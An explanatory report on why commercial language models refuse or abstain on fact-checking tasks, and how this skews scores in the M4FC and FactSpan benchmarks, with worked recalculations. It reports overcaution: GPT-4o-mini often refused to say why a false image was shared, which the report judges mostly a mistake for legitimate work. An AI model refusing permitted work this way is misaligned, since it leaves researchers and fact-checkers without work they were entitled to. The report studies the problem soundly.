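# Refusals by commercial language models on misinformation tasks, and their effect on benchmark results

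## What a refusal is and why fact-checking can set one off

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request, and many current models also accept pictures. In this report, a model is commercial if people use it through a company's app or programming interface (API) and the company keeps the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine a model's output. Companies train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. The same training sometimes makes a model refuse harmless work, including fact-checking.

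*M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) presents a collection built from 4,982 images that professional fact-checkers had already examined. One case is a set of old photographs of people in strange masks, which circulated with a Tamil caption saying they were taken during the Spanish flu, a hundred years ago. The photographs are real, but the caption is false. Fact-checkers traced one picture to a snowstorm in 1939, when women wore plastic face coverings, another to 1953, when two women put on surplus gas masks against air pollution, and a third to fashion photography of 1913. They also concluded that people shared the pictures to draw a parallel with COVID-19.

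Someone might give a model the photographs and the caption and ask why a person would have posted them. Geng and colleagues call this task claimant intent prediction, and they ask for one neutral sentence that begins "Motivation: To". The model can respond in four ways.

The model may give an answer, right or wrong, such as "to draw a parallel with COVID-19" or "to sell masks". It may instead give a *refusal*, in which the model itself declines all or part of the task on grounds of policy, safety or propriety. For example, it may reply that it can't speculate about a private person's motives, or that the request conflicts with its guidelines. An *abstention* is a reply such as "no verdict" or "not enough information", given because the model cannot or will not decide. Here, the model might write that the pictures and the caption don't contain enough to tell. In a *provider block*, the company's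 separate content filter stops the request or the reply, and only an error or a notice comes back. A *content-policy flag* is any sign, in the model's words or from a filter, that a request was treated as a breach of the company's rules.

Real replies are often less clear-cut. A model might describe the masks at length and offer advice on tracing old photographs, but never explain why anyone posted them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies such replies by whether they deliver all, a recognisable part, or none of the requested task. Helpful advice on another matter doesn't count. Auditors who put false news claims to chatbots sometimes use a wider category, the *non-response*, for any reply that neither repeats nor corrects the claim. This is convenient, but it can mix refusals with abstentions, which have different causes.

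### Where each reply comes from

Language models learn to refuse during training. Once a model can write fluent text, its developers train it further on example exchanges, some of which pair a harmful request with a reply that turns it down. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides such replies into a stock sentence of apology or inability and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. The paper attributes mistaken refusals mostly to the stock sentence, which recurs across requests on many subjects, so the model comes to associate it with surface wording. The model may then refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon because the request is worded much like one about blowing up a house.

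Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, find a related problem, in which models learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful requests. They call these parts refusal triggers. One of their examples asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deceit makes the request harmful, but training also associates "create a video" and even "can you help me" with refusal. Developers usually try to limit the effect by adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data, but Xue and colleagues argue that this works badly when those requests concern quite different things from the harmful ones.

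This could also affect fact-checking. Examples that teach a model not to write vaccine hoaxes will presumably mention vaccines, social media posts and health officials, and so will a request to check a vaccine hoax. The extension to fact-checking is an inference. Both papers experimented on fairly small models with public weights, and companies don't publish the training examples for their commercial models, so outsiders can't look up which phrases trigger refusals in those models.

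A provider block needs no such training in the model because it comes from a classifier, a second program that the company runs alongside the model to sort text into categories of risk. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that checks both the user's prompt and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and can also check the reply for personal information. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the filters for its Gemini models, the filters act on the probability that a text is unsafe and ignore how severe the harm would be. "The robot punched me" might therefore score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may well find the second sentence worse. Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models, but its protections against core harms such as child abuse stay on. A fact-checker's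 chance of meeting a block depends on the company and the settings as well as the request.

Google distinguishes between prompts that the filter blocks before they reach the model and replies that it blocks afterwards. When the filter blocks a prompt, the model never processes the request, so the missing answer is not evidence of what the model would have written.

Sources define "refusal" differently. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's API applies the label "refusal" when a classifier cuts off a reply, whereas a refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text. A researcher who counted only the label would therefore miss the refusals written by the model. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) count certain error codes as refusals, while Li and colleagues set filter blocks aside.

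A model abstains when it declines because it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer. For example, it can't check a claim about last week's flood if the flood came after its knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends, and the request supplies too little evidence to settle the claim. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) distinguishes in its title between declining for lack of ability and declining because the task seems improper, but much of the literature calls both "refusal". *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses the word for declining factual questions that a model can't answer from what it learned, and *RefusalBench* (2025) uses it for declining questions when the supplied search results don't support an answer. Declining is correct in both settings, and these papers test whether models do it when they should.

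Human fact-checkers abstain too, and sometimes publish a verdict of "unverified". But a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known answers, used to score and compare models) may not accept that as an answer. Geng and colleagues left the few unverified and mixed claims out of their true-or-false task. They also told the model not to refuse or reply that it had too little information, presumably because they expected some of both.

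A model's explanation for a refusal does not establish which cause was responsible, because the model learned to produce the explanation in training, just as it learned to refuse. Dai and colleagues sort the stated reasons into length, content policy, unverified information and legal risk, but do not take any of them at face value. A reply that cites the knowledge cut-off might have been triggered more by a politician's name in the prompt, and a reply that cites policy might come from a model that lacked the information to answer. Li and colleagues record the stated reason (none, lack of capacity, policy, or ethics) separately from what the reply delivers, since some replies announce a refusal and then carry out the task, and others do the reverse. The distinction between refusal and abstention depends on the wording of the reply, so it is only as reliable as that wording.

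### Why fact-checking looks like a forbidden request

A fact-checker extracts the claim from a post, works out who made it and why, gathers evidence, and gives a verdict. Geng and colleagues turn this work into six tasks for a model, because checking a picture also means testing whether it is fake, finding its original context, and confirming the place it shows. These steps are ordinary journalism, but out of context nearly every one resembles a request that a company might want its model to refuse.

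Extracting the claim from a false post means writing down a falsehood. The post may consist of a joke, a slogan and a picture, and the fact-checker has to turn it into one plain statement that evidence could confirm or refute, such as the claim that people wore these masks during the Spanish flu. When Geng and colleagues prepared their dataset, they also had words like "purported" removed from the claims because such words reveal the verdict. That is sensible in a test, but it leaves a piece of misinformation with no warning attached.

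The difficulty involves what philosophers call the use-mention distinction. Someone who writes that a vaccine alters DNA *uses* the claim, while someone who writes that this claim is false only *mentions* it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models of the time often confused the two and classified corrections as misinformation. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. But a correction usually has to repeat some of the false claim's words, so it can still set off a filter or trained habit that responds to those words.

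Asking about intent raises a different worry, because the answer attributes a motive to a person on slight evidence. The motives in M4FC include sarcasm and support for a political figure. If the person who shared the picture is named, the task starts to look like a request to profile their political views or accuse them of lying. Some caution is reasonable, because a wrong guess about a named person's motives is more likely to harm them than a wrong date for a photograph.

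Gathering evidence can also resemble a harmful request. To recover a picture's context, a model has to say who appears in it, when and where it was taken, and why. To confirm the location, it compares the picture with a map or satellite view. Someone trying to find a stranger from a snapshot would want the same help, and Microsoft's filter lists stalking under violence. Gathering evidence also adds text to the request. Geng and colleagues ran a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online, and supplied up to twenty of the resulting web pages with a claim. If the picture comes from a war, those pages will probably describe the war, and each adds text in which a classifier may detect violence.

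Giving a verdict can look like taking sides, since the claims that most need checking are often disputed. A model trained not to spread unverified statements about real people may also decline if the events are recent.

The subject matter makes refusals more likely. Geng and colleagues warn that many of their images show real events, including graphic violence, and that their annotations name some of the people shown. Checking medical and electoral claims also resembles harmful requests. To check a false cure, a user has to ask what dose people are taking and what it does to them, as someone seeking dangerous medical advice would. Checking a rumour that polling day has moved requires stating the wrong date, which a message meant to keep people from voting would also do. Companies do have rules against producing misinformation, and some requests close to fact-checking break them.

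A refusal may or may not be a mistake. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines *over-refusal* in the usual way, as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. A stock example, which appears in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a running program. That request is clearly benign, but people disagree about which requests involving misinformation are. For those, it is more useful to define over-refusal narrowly, as refusing a request that is legitimate and that the company's own rules allow. If a model refuses because a bad rule requires it to, the problem is the rule.

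*Coverage* is the share of test items that get a usable answer. A model that answers eighty out of a hundred questions about captioned photographs has a coverage of 80 percent, whether the other twenty ended in refusals, abstentions or blocks. Whoever runs the benchmark must count those twenty as errors, count them as successes on the view that declining was safe, or leave them out. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) leaves out cases where models refused to edit offensive texts. The choice can change a model's score and which of two models ranks higher.

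## GPT-4o-mini and the question of why a false image was shared

Geng and colleagues asked five models why people had shared the images in M4FC. Two of the models were commercial, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, and three had public weights. Gemini did best. Geng and colleagues say GPT-4o-mini did badly because it "often refuses to execute the task", flagging the request as a potential policy violation. They publish no refusal rate, so it is unclear whether the model refused a fifth of the items or most of them.

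Both commercial models date from 2024 and are several generations behind the ones companies now sell, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would respond. The study is still a good case to start with because the refusals are included in an ordinary table of scores, and readers can work out how much they could have affected those scores.

### What the models had to do

M4FC pairs 4,982 images with 6,980 claims in ten languages. The images come from articles by 22 fact-checking organisations. Factly, in India, supplied about a fifth of the images, and others came from organisations in Jordan, Kenya, Peru and Germany. Geng and colleagues kept the most recent 30 percent of the images, roughly 1,500 from 2023 and 2024, for testing. Claimant intent prediction, one of the six tasks, has only 489 test items, presumably because fact-checkers often don't record a motive.

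Geng and colleagues produced the reference answers by giving each fact-checking article to GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, and having it fill in about twenty fields, including the claimant's "intent or agenda behind making the claim". Pairs of paid annotators then compared the labels with the articles. Both accepted the motive label in 73 percent of cases, and at least one did in 98 percent. Geng and colleagues later checked the whole test set themselves and found errors in 0.7 percent of its labels. The labels are therefore a good record of what the fact-checkers wrote. It is harder to know whether the fact-checkers were right, because the claimant is often just "social media users" and Geng and colleagues did not contact the claimants.

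The prompt for the intent task opens with "You are a helpful assistant supporting fact-checking" and then requests help predicting "the user's motivation/intention for sharing this image". The model gets the claim and the image, but not the fact-checkers' article. Some images include the text of the post.

Identifying why a false image was shared is hard even for a model that does not refuse the task. One German post in M4FC shows two photographs taken more than a century apart, with a sarcastic comment inviting the reader to admire the ever-rising sea level. Gemini missed the sarcasm when it extracted the claim, and a model that misses it will probably also infer the opposite of the real motive.

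### How the scores treat a refusal

Geng and colleagues scored the replies by comparing their wording with the reference answer and by having another model judge their meaning. Neither method has a category for refusals.

One of the wording measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and sets its length against the lengths of the two texts. For the masks in the Spanish flu example, the reference motive is "To draw parallels between the COVID-19 pandemic and the Spanish Flu pandemic". Some invented replies illustrate what happens:

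| Invented reply | What it is | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| To compare COVID-19 with an earlier pandemic | Right answer | 32 |
| To sell masks to people worried about the pandemic | Wrong answer | 29 |
| I can't say why someone shared a picture of masks during the Spanish Flu pandemic | Refusal that repeats the claim | 30 |
| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that | Bare refusal | 0 |

The wrong answer gets nearly full credit for containing "to", "the" and "pandemic". A refusal can score anywhere from zero to about as much as a correct answer, depending on how much of the claim it repeats. METEOR, a related measure, also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, but quoting the claim would raise a refusal's score in the same way.

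BERTScore partly compares meaning. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its sense in context. The program then matches each word with the closest one in the other text and averages how similar the pairs are. Two sentences about the same picture will usually be somewhat similar, so a long refusal that discusses the picture earns partial credit here too.

The judge was GPT-4o, used with G-Eval, a method in which a language model marks a text against written criteria. It compared each reply with the reference motive and gave a mark from 1 (contradicts or misrepresents the reference) to 5 (fully faithful to it). A refusal fits neither description, but a judge would most likely give it a 1. The published scores are percentages, and the method of conversion matters a good deal. A mark of 1 becomes 20 percent if it is divided by five, but 0 percent if the scale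 is adjusted so that the lowest mark counts as zero.

Geng and colleagues report G-Eval scores by quarter from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. They tested whether the models did better on events from before their knowledge cut-offs and found no sign that they did. GPT-4o-mini scored between 27 and 35, Gemini-1.5-Flash between 38 and 49, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model with public weights, between 26 and 37. The last column below is not in the paper. It is an unweighted average of the seven quarters, so it ignores any difference in the number of items per quarter.

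| Model | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | G-Eval, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 17.1 | 8.7 | 45.7 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.4 | 7.9 | 34.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 5.5 | 30.2 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11.8 | 5.4 | 32.0 | 29.0 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 15.3 | 8.0 | 32.2 | 28.3 |

GPT-4o-mini comes last on ROUGE-L and BERTScore but third when GPT-4o is the judge. Refusals could produce this pattern, because a wrong answer in the right form overlaps somewhat with the reference and a bare refusal doesn't, while a judge may well give both the lowest mark. This is only a possible explanation, since the differences among the bottom three are small and GPT-4o might also favour the style of a closely related model. Still, anyone who picks a metric for this task is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how heavily to penalise a refusal.

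### How much refusal would explain the gap

GPT-4o-mini averages about 30 on G-Eval and Gemini about 42. If we assume that GPT-4o-mini's answers were exactly as good as Gemini's when it didn't refuse, we can estimate what share of refusals would account for the whole difference. Geng and colleagues do not attempt this calculation, and the result would be only as reliable as its assumptions.

Let *r* be the share of items that GPT-4o-mini refused and *s* the score that a refusal received. The average is then a mixture of answers worth 42.0 and refusals worth *s*:

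30.1 = (1 − *r*) × 42.0 + *r* × *s*

which gives

*r* = (42.0 − 30.1) / (42.0 − *s*)

*r* is about 28 percent (some 140 of the 489 items) if a refusal scored 0, and about 54 percent (some 260 items) if it scored 20. Either figure would fit the word "often".

The same equation can run in the other direction. For any assumed refusal rate, it gives the average that GPT-4o-mini must have reached on the items it did answer (its answered-only score):

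| Assumed refusal rate | Answered-only score if a refusal scored 0 | Answered-only score if a refusal scored 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 31 |
| 28% | 42 | 34 |
| 54% | 66 | 42 |

A score of 66 is hard to believe, since no other model came close. So if refusals scored 0, GPT-4o-mini probably refused well under half the items. The table doesn't otherwise show how often it refused, because a model that answers everything rather poorly can have the same average as one that answers well but refuses a quarter of the time.

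Other tasks in M4FC give mixed evidence on whether GPT-4o-mini was as able as Gemini. GPT-4o-mini gave better verdicts in eight of the ten languages when neither model had web evidence, but it was clearly worse at checking locations and recovering a picture's context. If its answers about intent were only as good as Qwen's, refusals on 5 percent of items (if each refusal scored 0) or 13 percent (if each scored 20) would explain its small deficit against Qwen. Most of its gap to Gemini would then be due to a difference in ability.

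A model probably doesn't refuse at random. If GPT-4o-mini refused mainly the political items, and political motives are easier to guess than others, its answers to the remaining items would understate its ability, whereas they would overstate it if the refused items were mainly obscure ones. Comparing the models only on items that both answered would help, but that requires the individual replies.

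Researchers can avoid most of this by counting refusals. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the version of GPT-4o that accepts audio and found that it got almost nothing right on some tasks that other models did well. The replies included stock apologies, so they reported a refusal rate for each task alongside its score, which lets readers see which low scores to distrust. The model refused tasks such as identifying a speaker and judging a speaker's age, but also some where it is hard to see any safety concern, such as counting the speakers in a recording. Lin and colleagues did not try to get round the refusals, because they wanted a fair comparison with other models, and they accept that the scores therefore don't measure what GPT-4o could do.

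### What might have set off the refusals

GPT-4o accurately filled in the intent field for the same dataset, so OpenAI's models did not refuse to address motives in every case. However, GPT-4o is the larger model, and intent was only one of about twenty fields. It also worked from articles in which journalists had already discussed the motive, so it could repeat a fact-checker's conclusion instead of guessing about a stranger. Because the two cases differed in all these ways, comparing them doesn't isolate a single cause.

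GPT-4o-mini also cooperated when Geng and colleagues asked it whether claims were true. They wrote "Please do not refuse" in that prompt and said that the prediction would assist professional fact-checkers. On English claims, the model reached an F1 score (a measure out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms) of 72 without web evidence and 78 with it, while Qwen reached 69 and 74. Frequent refusals would probably have made GPT-4o-mini's scores much lower. The intent prompt has no such request. Adding one and running the 489 items again would have taken little effort, and a large change in the score would have suggested that much of the deficit came from refusals.

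One possible cause is a reluctance to make inferences about people. According to the OpenAI documentation that Lin and colleagues summarise, the company trained GPT-4o to refuse "ungrounded inferences" about a speaker, including the speaker's personality and political attributes. That rule concerns voices, but a similar rule for pictures might cover the many political motives in M4FC, such as support for Donald Trump. GPT-4o-mini was also the worst of the five models at naming the people in a picture, scoring 20 against Gemini's 45. This is consistent with a tendency not to identify people, but the model also came last, narrowly, at naming objects, plants and buildings, so it may have been weak at this kind of work in general.

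The little evidence available suggests that pictures make models less cautious about harmful requests. In experiments reported in *MMAligner* (2026), models refused such requests less often when part of the request was in a picture than when it was all in text. Pictures might still make models more cautious about harmless requests.

*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison using written news without pictures. Fact-checkers labeled 1,600 articles and, for the 584 that contained disinformation, recorded up to five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting hostility between social groups. Asked to pick all the aims that applied, GPT-4o-mini scored 46 out of 100, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 40 and behind Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 57. It therefore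 gave usable answers to a question that is, if anything, more accusatory than the one in M4FC, which makes a general aversion to discussing motives less likely. However, the question was about the author of an article, and the model chose from a fixed list.

The wording of the M4FC prompt seems at least as plausible a cause. In most of a chat model's training text, "the user" is the person typing. A request to predict "the user's motivation/intention" might therefore look like a request to profile a customer, despite the opening line about fact-checking. The phrase "the fact-checkers want to know why this picture circulated" would not suggest this. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o's refusal rate on one task, deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker, differed greatly between datasets. They suspect that the instructions or the sound quality caused the difference. Nobody appears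 to have tried different wordings on M4FC.

The effect of model size is harder to assess, and one benchmark that seems well suited to the question has puzzling results. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play news creators with set intentions and produced 12,000 picture-and-caption pairs from genuine news reports. They then asked 14 models whether each pair was deliberately misleading and, if so, which of eight areas of society the creator wanted to influence. On misleading captions, GPT-4o scored 66.5 out of 100 on the question about influence, while GPT-4o-mini scored 2.0.

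Wu and colleagues never mention refusals, and GPT-4o-mini's score of 2.0 may have another cause. A model that judged a pair honest had to answer "NA" on influence, and GPT-4o-mini judged most of the misleading pairs honest. But it recognised 46 percent of the heavily distorted captions and still scored only 3 on the influence behind them. Wrong guesses alone can hardly explain this, because "Psychological and Emotional Manipulation" was a correct choice for 1,911 of the 2,000 heavily distorted captions, and a model that always ticked that box would have done better. Most of the answers must have been missing or unusable. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model with public weights, also scored about zero, although it recognised 59 percent of the same captions. A failure to follow the required answer format could produce such scores without any refusals. Whatever the cause, the published figure appears to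 measure how well a model understands intent but probably doesn't for these models.

Earlier research on intent didn't have this difficulty. Da, Forbes and colleagues (2020), in *Edited Media Understanding*, collected 48,000 questions and answers about digitally altered photographs, including "Why would someone create this edit?" They trained a model on such answers, and people rated 40 percent of its replies as accurate. The rest were presumably poor answers rather than refusals, since the model was trained only to answer these questions. Researchers now use general-purpose chat models, which are much more capable but have been trained by their makers to refuse some requests for other purposes.

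Neither study shows whether a recognisable person makes a model more likely to refuse. Wu and colleagues left out news about named individuals to limit harm. Da and colleagues' photographs show recognisable people, since the search terms included names such as Barack Obama. However, the models tested on them were not chat models trained to refuse. M4FC could help answer the question, because it contains real people and some of their names. Someone would need to sort its items by whether a person is identifiable and count the refusals in each group.

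None of these studies tests a model released in 2026. The newest models tested are spring 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which Wu and colleagues used. Modzelewski and colleagues used older models. It is therefore unknown whether current commercial models refuse to say why someone shared a false picture, though a few hundred API requests would probably be enough to find out.

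### Whether refusing was right, and what it cost

For most of the 489 items, refusing was probably a mistake. The prompt states a legitimate purpose, the claimant is usually anonymous, and a fact-checking organisation has already published its view of the motive. A wrong guess would go to a researcher "for further analysis" and harm nobody. Caution is more justified when the image shows an account name, but even then the model could say what the post seems designed to achieve without claiming to know what the person intended. When the picture and the claim give no clue to the motive, the honest reply is to abstain.

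These refusals are over-refusals in the strict sense only if OpenAI's rules allowed the task, and the rule about ungrounded inferences leaves some doubt about that. If OpenAI meant to forbid guesses about why people post pictures, GPT-4o-mini was only following a rule that is too broad for this purpose.

The practical damage to fact-checking was small, to judge by an experiment in which Geng and colleagues gave models the results of the other tasks before asking for a verdict:

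| Information given with the claim | GPT-4o-mini, verdict F1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| Predicted motive | 71.8 | 64.3 |
| Motive from the fact-check | 72.8 | 69.1 |
| Picture's true context from the fact-check | 88.9 | 84.1 |

The figures don't show that predicted motives improve the verdicts, although Geng and colleagues write that adding some or all of the predicted results does. A predicted motive made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini and lowered Qwen's score by more than four points, perhaps because a confident but wrong motive is misleading. Even the fact-checkers' account of the motive added less than a point for either model, while the true context of the picture added 17 points for GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini had refused every question about intent, a newsroom's verdicts would have been almost as good, but it would have needed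 another model to learn who was spreading old photographs and why.

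## GPT-4o's missing verdicts on 61,514 claims

Geng and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini not to refuse when they asked it whether claims were true. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) instead asked five models to label 61,514 claims true or false, or to write "no verdict" if they could not decide. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.31 percent, but it gave no verdict on 43.02 percent of the claims. It ranks first only if those roughly 26,000 claims are left out of the score.

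### The claims and the prompt

The collection, called FactSpan, covers 30 languages and the years 2007 to 2024. Saju and colleagues built it by adding newer fact-checks from recognised organisations to an older multilingual dataset. It has 23,215 claims in English but only 118 in Khmer. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to remove claims that were too fragmentary to check or that relied on a picture or video. Fact-checkers rate claims on many scales, so the researchers converted every rating to true or false, counting "half-true" and "misleading" as false.

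The models received the claims in batches, without any evidence, and had to reply with labels only. The prompt's only explanation of the extra label was "If a verdict cannot be reached, use 'no verdict'." GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo are commercial OpenAI models, and the other three models have public weights.

| Model | Published accuracy | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.31% | 43.02% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.44% | 16.57% |
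| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.82% | 10.36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.55% | 25.57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.41% | 36.68% |

The paper's introduction gives a slightly different accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, 62.73 percent, which would still leave it third.

### What the 73 percent measures

GPT-4o gave a verdict on 56.98 percent of the claims, so it could not have judged more than that share of all the claims correctly. The published accuracy of 73.31 percent must therefore be calculated only on the claims it answered.

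Saju and colleagues' supplement shows that they did not count each "no verdict" as a success. It describes a further test on 3,033 newer claims, of which 1,970 concerned events after GPT-4o's knowledge cut-off. GPT-4o gave verdicts on 917 of these, with a reported accuracy of 83.5332 percent. Getting 766 right out of 917 gives that figure, and no whole number out of 1,970 does.

The supplement also settles the question for GPT-3.5, which gave no verdict on 34.7 percent of the newer claims but has an accuracy of about 75 percent on them. The calculations below assume that the researchers used the same rule for the other three models. This seems likely, but the published totals don't prove it.

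### The ranking under other rules

The answered-only score and the all-items score differ only in what they divide by:

answered-only score = correct verdicts / verdicts given

all-items score = correct verdicts / all claims = answered-only score × coverage

GPT-4o's all-items score is 0.7331 × 0.5698, or about 41.8 percent. This score counts every missing verdict as wrong, so it is also a lower bound on what the model would have scored if the prompt had forced it to choose. Counting every missing verdict as right gives the upper bound, which is the all-items score plus the no-verdict rate: 41.8 + 43.0, or 84.8 percent.

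| Model | Correct, share of all claims (all-items score) | Wrong, share of all claims | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.9% | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 32.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.6% | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.8% | 29.5% | 70.5% |

GPT-4o falls from first place to third. It gave about 25,700 correct verdicts, while the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 gave about 35,600. Using the lower accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B would reduce that model's all-items score to 56.2 percent but wouldn't change the ranking.

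The same reversal appears in the six claims for which Saju and colleagues print the models' verdicts. GPT-4o judged one, a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so came from a laboratory, and correctly called it false. GPT-3.5 judged five and got two right. GPT-4o therefore scores higher when only answered claims count, by 100 percent to 40, but lower when all six count, by one correct verdict to two.

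The all-items score has a serious fault of its own because it rewards guessing on true-or-false questions. If GPT-4o had guessed at random on each claim it left open, its score would have risen by about 21 points to 63.3 percent, the highest of the five models. If all five had done so, GPT-3.5 would have led with 66.2 percent and GPT-4o would have come second. GPT-4o could quite possibly have done better than chance on those claims. Its bounds are so wide that they contain GPT-3.5's entire range, so the data don't show which of the two would have scored higher if neither could abstain.

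Comparisons between languages have the same problem. GPT-3.5's error rate ranged from 12.5 percent in Dutch to 49.9 percent in Serbian, apparently counting only the claims it judged. A low error rate could mean that the model had accurate information about the country or that it gave no verdict on the harder claims. The supplement charts the no-verdict rates, which vary by language, but gives no numbers, so readers can't calculate all-items scores for each language.

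### Whether these were refusals

Saju and colleagues call the no-verdict rate a "refusal rate". The term is misleading because the models were abstaining with a label that the prompt offered for that purpose.

Some of these replies may still have been refusals in effect. A model reluctant to judge a politician's words could have used the same label, and since the prompt allowed no explanation, the two cases would look identical. The researchers also don't explain how they recorded replies that fitted none of the labels. One sensitive claim might also have affected the replies to others in its batch.

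Some abstentions were plainly right. One of the six printed items is an Italian phrase meaning "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration", which looks like a headline and asserts nothing. None of the five models gave a verdict. The fact-checkers' rating was "mostly true", presumably of something said elsewhere, so the all-items score counts all five correct abstentions as errors.

The newer claims offer a partial test of why the models abstained. GPT-3.5's no-verdict rate doubled on them, from 16.6 to 34.7 percent, while GPT-4o's rose from 43.0 to 51.6 percent. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the limits of their knowledge. This is plausible for GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in September 2021, but it explains much less about GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 53 percent of the claims about events after its cut-off and, as the published totals imply,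 on about 48 percent of the rest. The gap should be much wider if ignorance of recent events were the main cause. GPT-4o may instead have been cautious about obscure local facts or avoided contentious subjects. A breakdown of its missing verdicts by topic would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper's only breakdown by topic is of GPT-3.5's error rates.

The low rate for Llama 3.1 8B may have little to do with its size. The researchers ran a compressed copy on their own server, and on the newer claims it gave far fewer "no verdict" replies than a copy hosted by another company. The name they give for their copy is Meta's name for the version not trained to follow instructions. If they used that version, it also lacked the training in which models usually learn to decline.

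### When no verdict is the right verdict

A fact-checker shouldn't rule a claim true or false when the available evidence doesn't settle it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which uses a language model to check claims about encyclopedia subjects, makes this a strict rule. The model may call a claim refuted only if the evidence contains something incompatible with it. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". According to *LLMpedia*, a model without this rule treats missing evidence as contradiction and so labels too many claims false.

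The models in FactSpan could use only what they had learned in training. A model that has never encountered the export figures of Serbian farms in early 2011, the subject of another of the printed claims, has no good basis for a verdict. Professional fact-checkers had already rated every claim, however, so someone with a search engine and enough time could usually have reached one. GPT-4o's abstentions were therefore often reasonable, but the claims still needed verdicts.

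How much the missing verdicts matter depends on what happens to those claims next. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that when a declined case passes to another decision maker, the output of the whole system is what counts. In a newsroom where people check the claims a model leaves undecided, GPT-4o would have passed them about 26,500 claims and made 9,400 errors, while GPT-3.5 would have passed them 10,200 and made 15,700 errors.

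To quantify this trade-off, suppose a correct verdict earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong verdict loses *c* points. With *c* = 1, GPT-3.5 leads GPT-4o by 32.4 points to 26.6 per hundred claims. With *c* = 2, GPT-4o leads by 11.4 to 6.9. They tie when *c* is about 1.6. A news organisation would probably set the penalty for publishing a wrong verdict considerably higher than that, so GPT-4o may well have been the better choice for it. This is a better argument for GPT-4o than its headline accuracy, because it takes the missing verdicts into account.

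With a penalty of *c*, answering improves a model's score on average when its chance of being right is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is one half for *c* = 1 and two thirds for *c* = 2. The FactSpan prompt stated no penalty, so each model in effect applied its own threshold. The results therefore reflect differences in caution as well as knowledge.

A risk-coverage curve can separate the two. To draw one, a researcher obtains a confidence figure for every answer and ranks the answers from most to least confident. The curve shows how the error rate changes as coverage grows to include less confident answers. A smaller area under it is better. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for models that sort requests in twelve languages, gives the example of a model that was right on 77.3 percent of all items but on 83.3 percent of the four fifths it was most confident about. It must have been wrong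 on about 47 percent of the rest, about twice its overall error rate.

FactSpan gives only one point on this curve for each model. GPT-4o was wrong in 27 percent of its verdicts at a coverage of 57 percent, and GPT-3.5 in 31 percent at a coverage of 83 percent. GPT-3.5 could have matched GPT-4o's error rate and coverage by withholding another 16,300 verdicts, provided that 39 percent of those were wrong. That share is not much higher than its overall error rate, so even a fairly poor measure of its uncertainty would have been enough to choose which verdicts to withhold. GPT-4o's apparent advantage in accuracy might therefore come largely from giving verdicts on fewer claims.

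*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) applies this approach to fact-checking. The approach requires usable confidence figures, which are hard to get. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages and found that the larger models were more accurate but less confident than the smaller ones. If that holds generally, using one confidence threshold for all models would penalise the more accurate ones.

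### How other studies count missing verdicts

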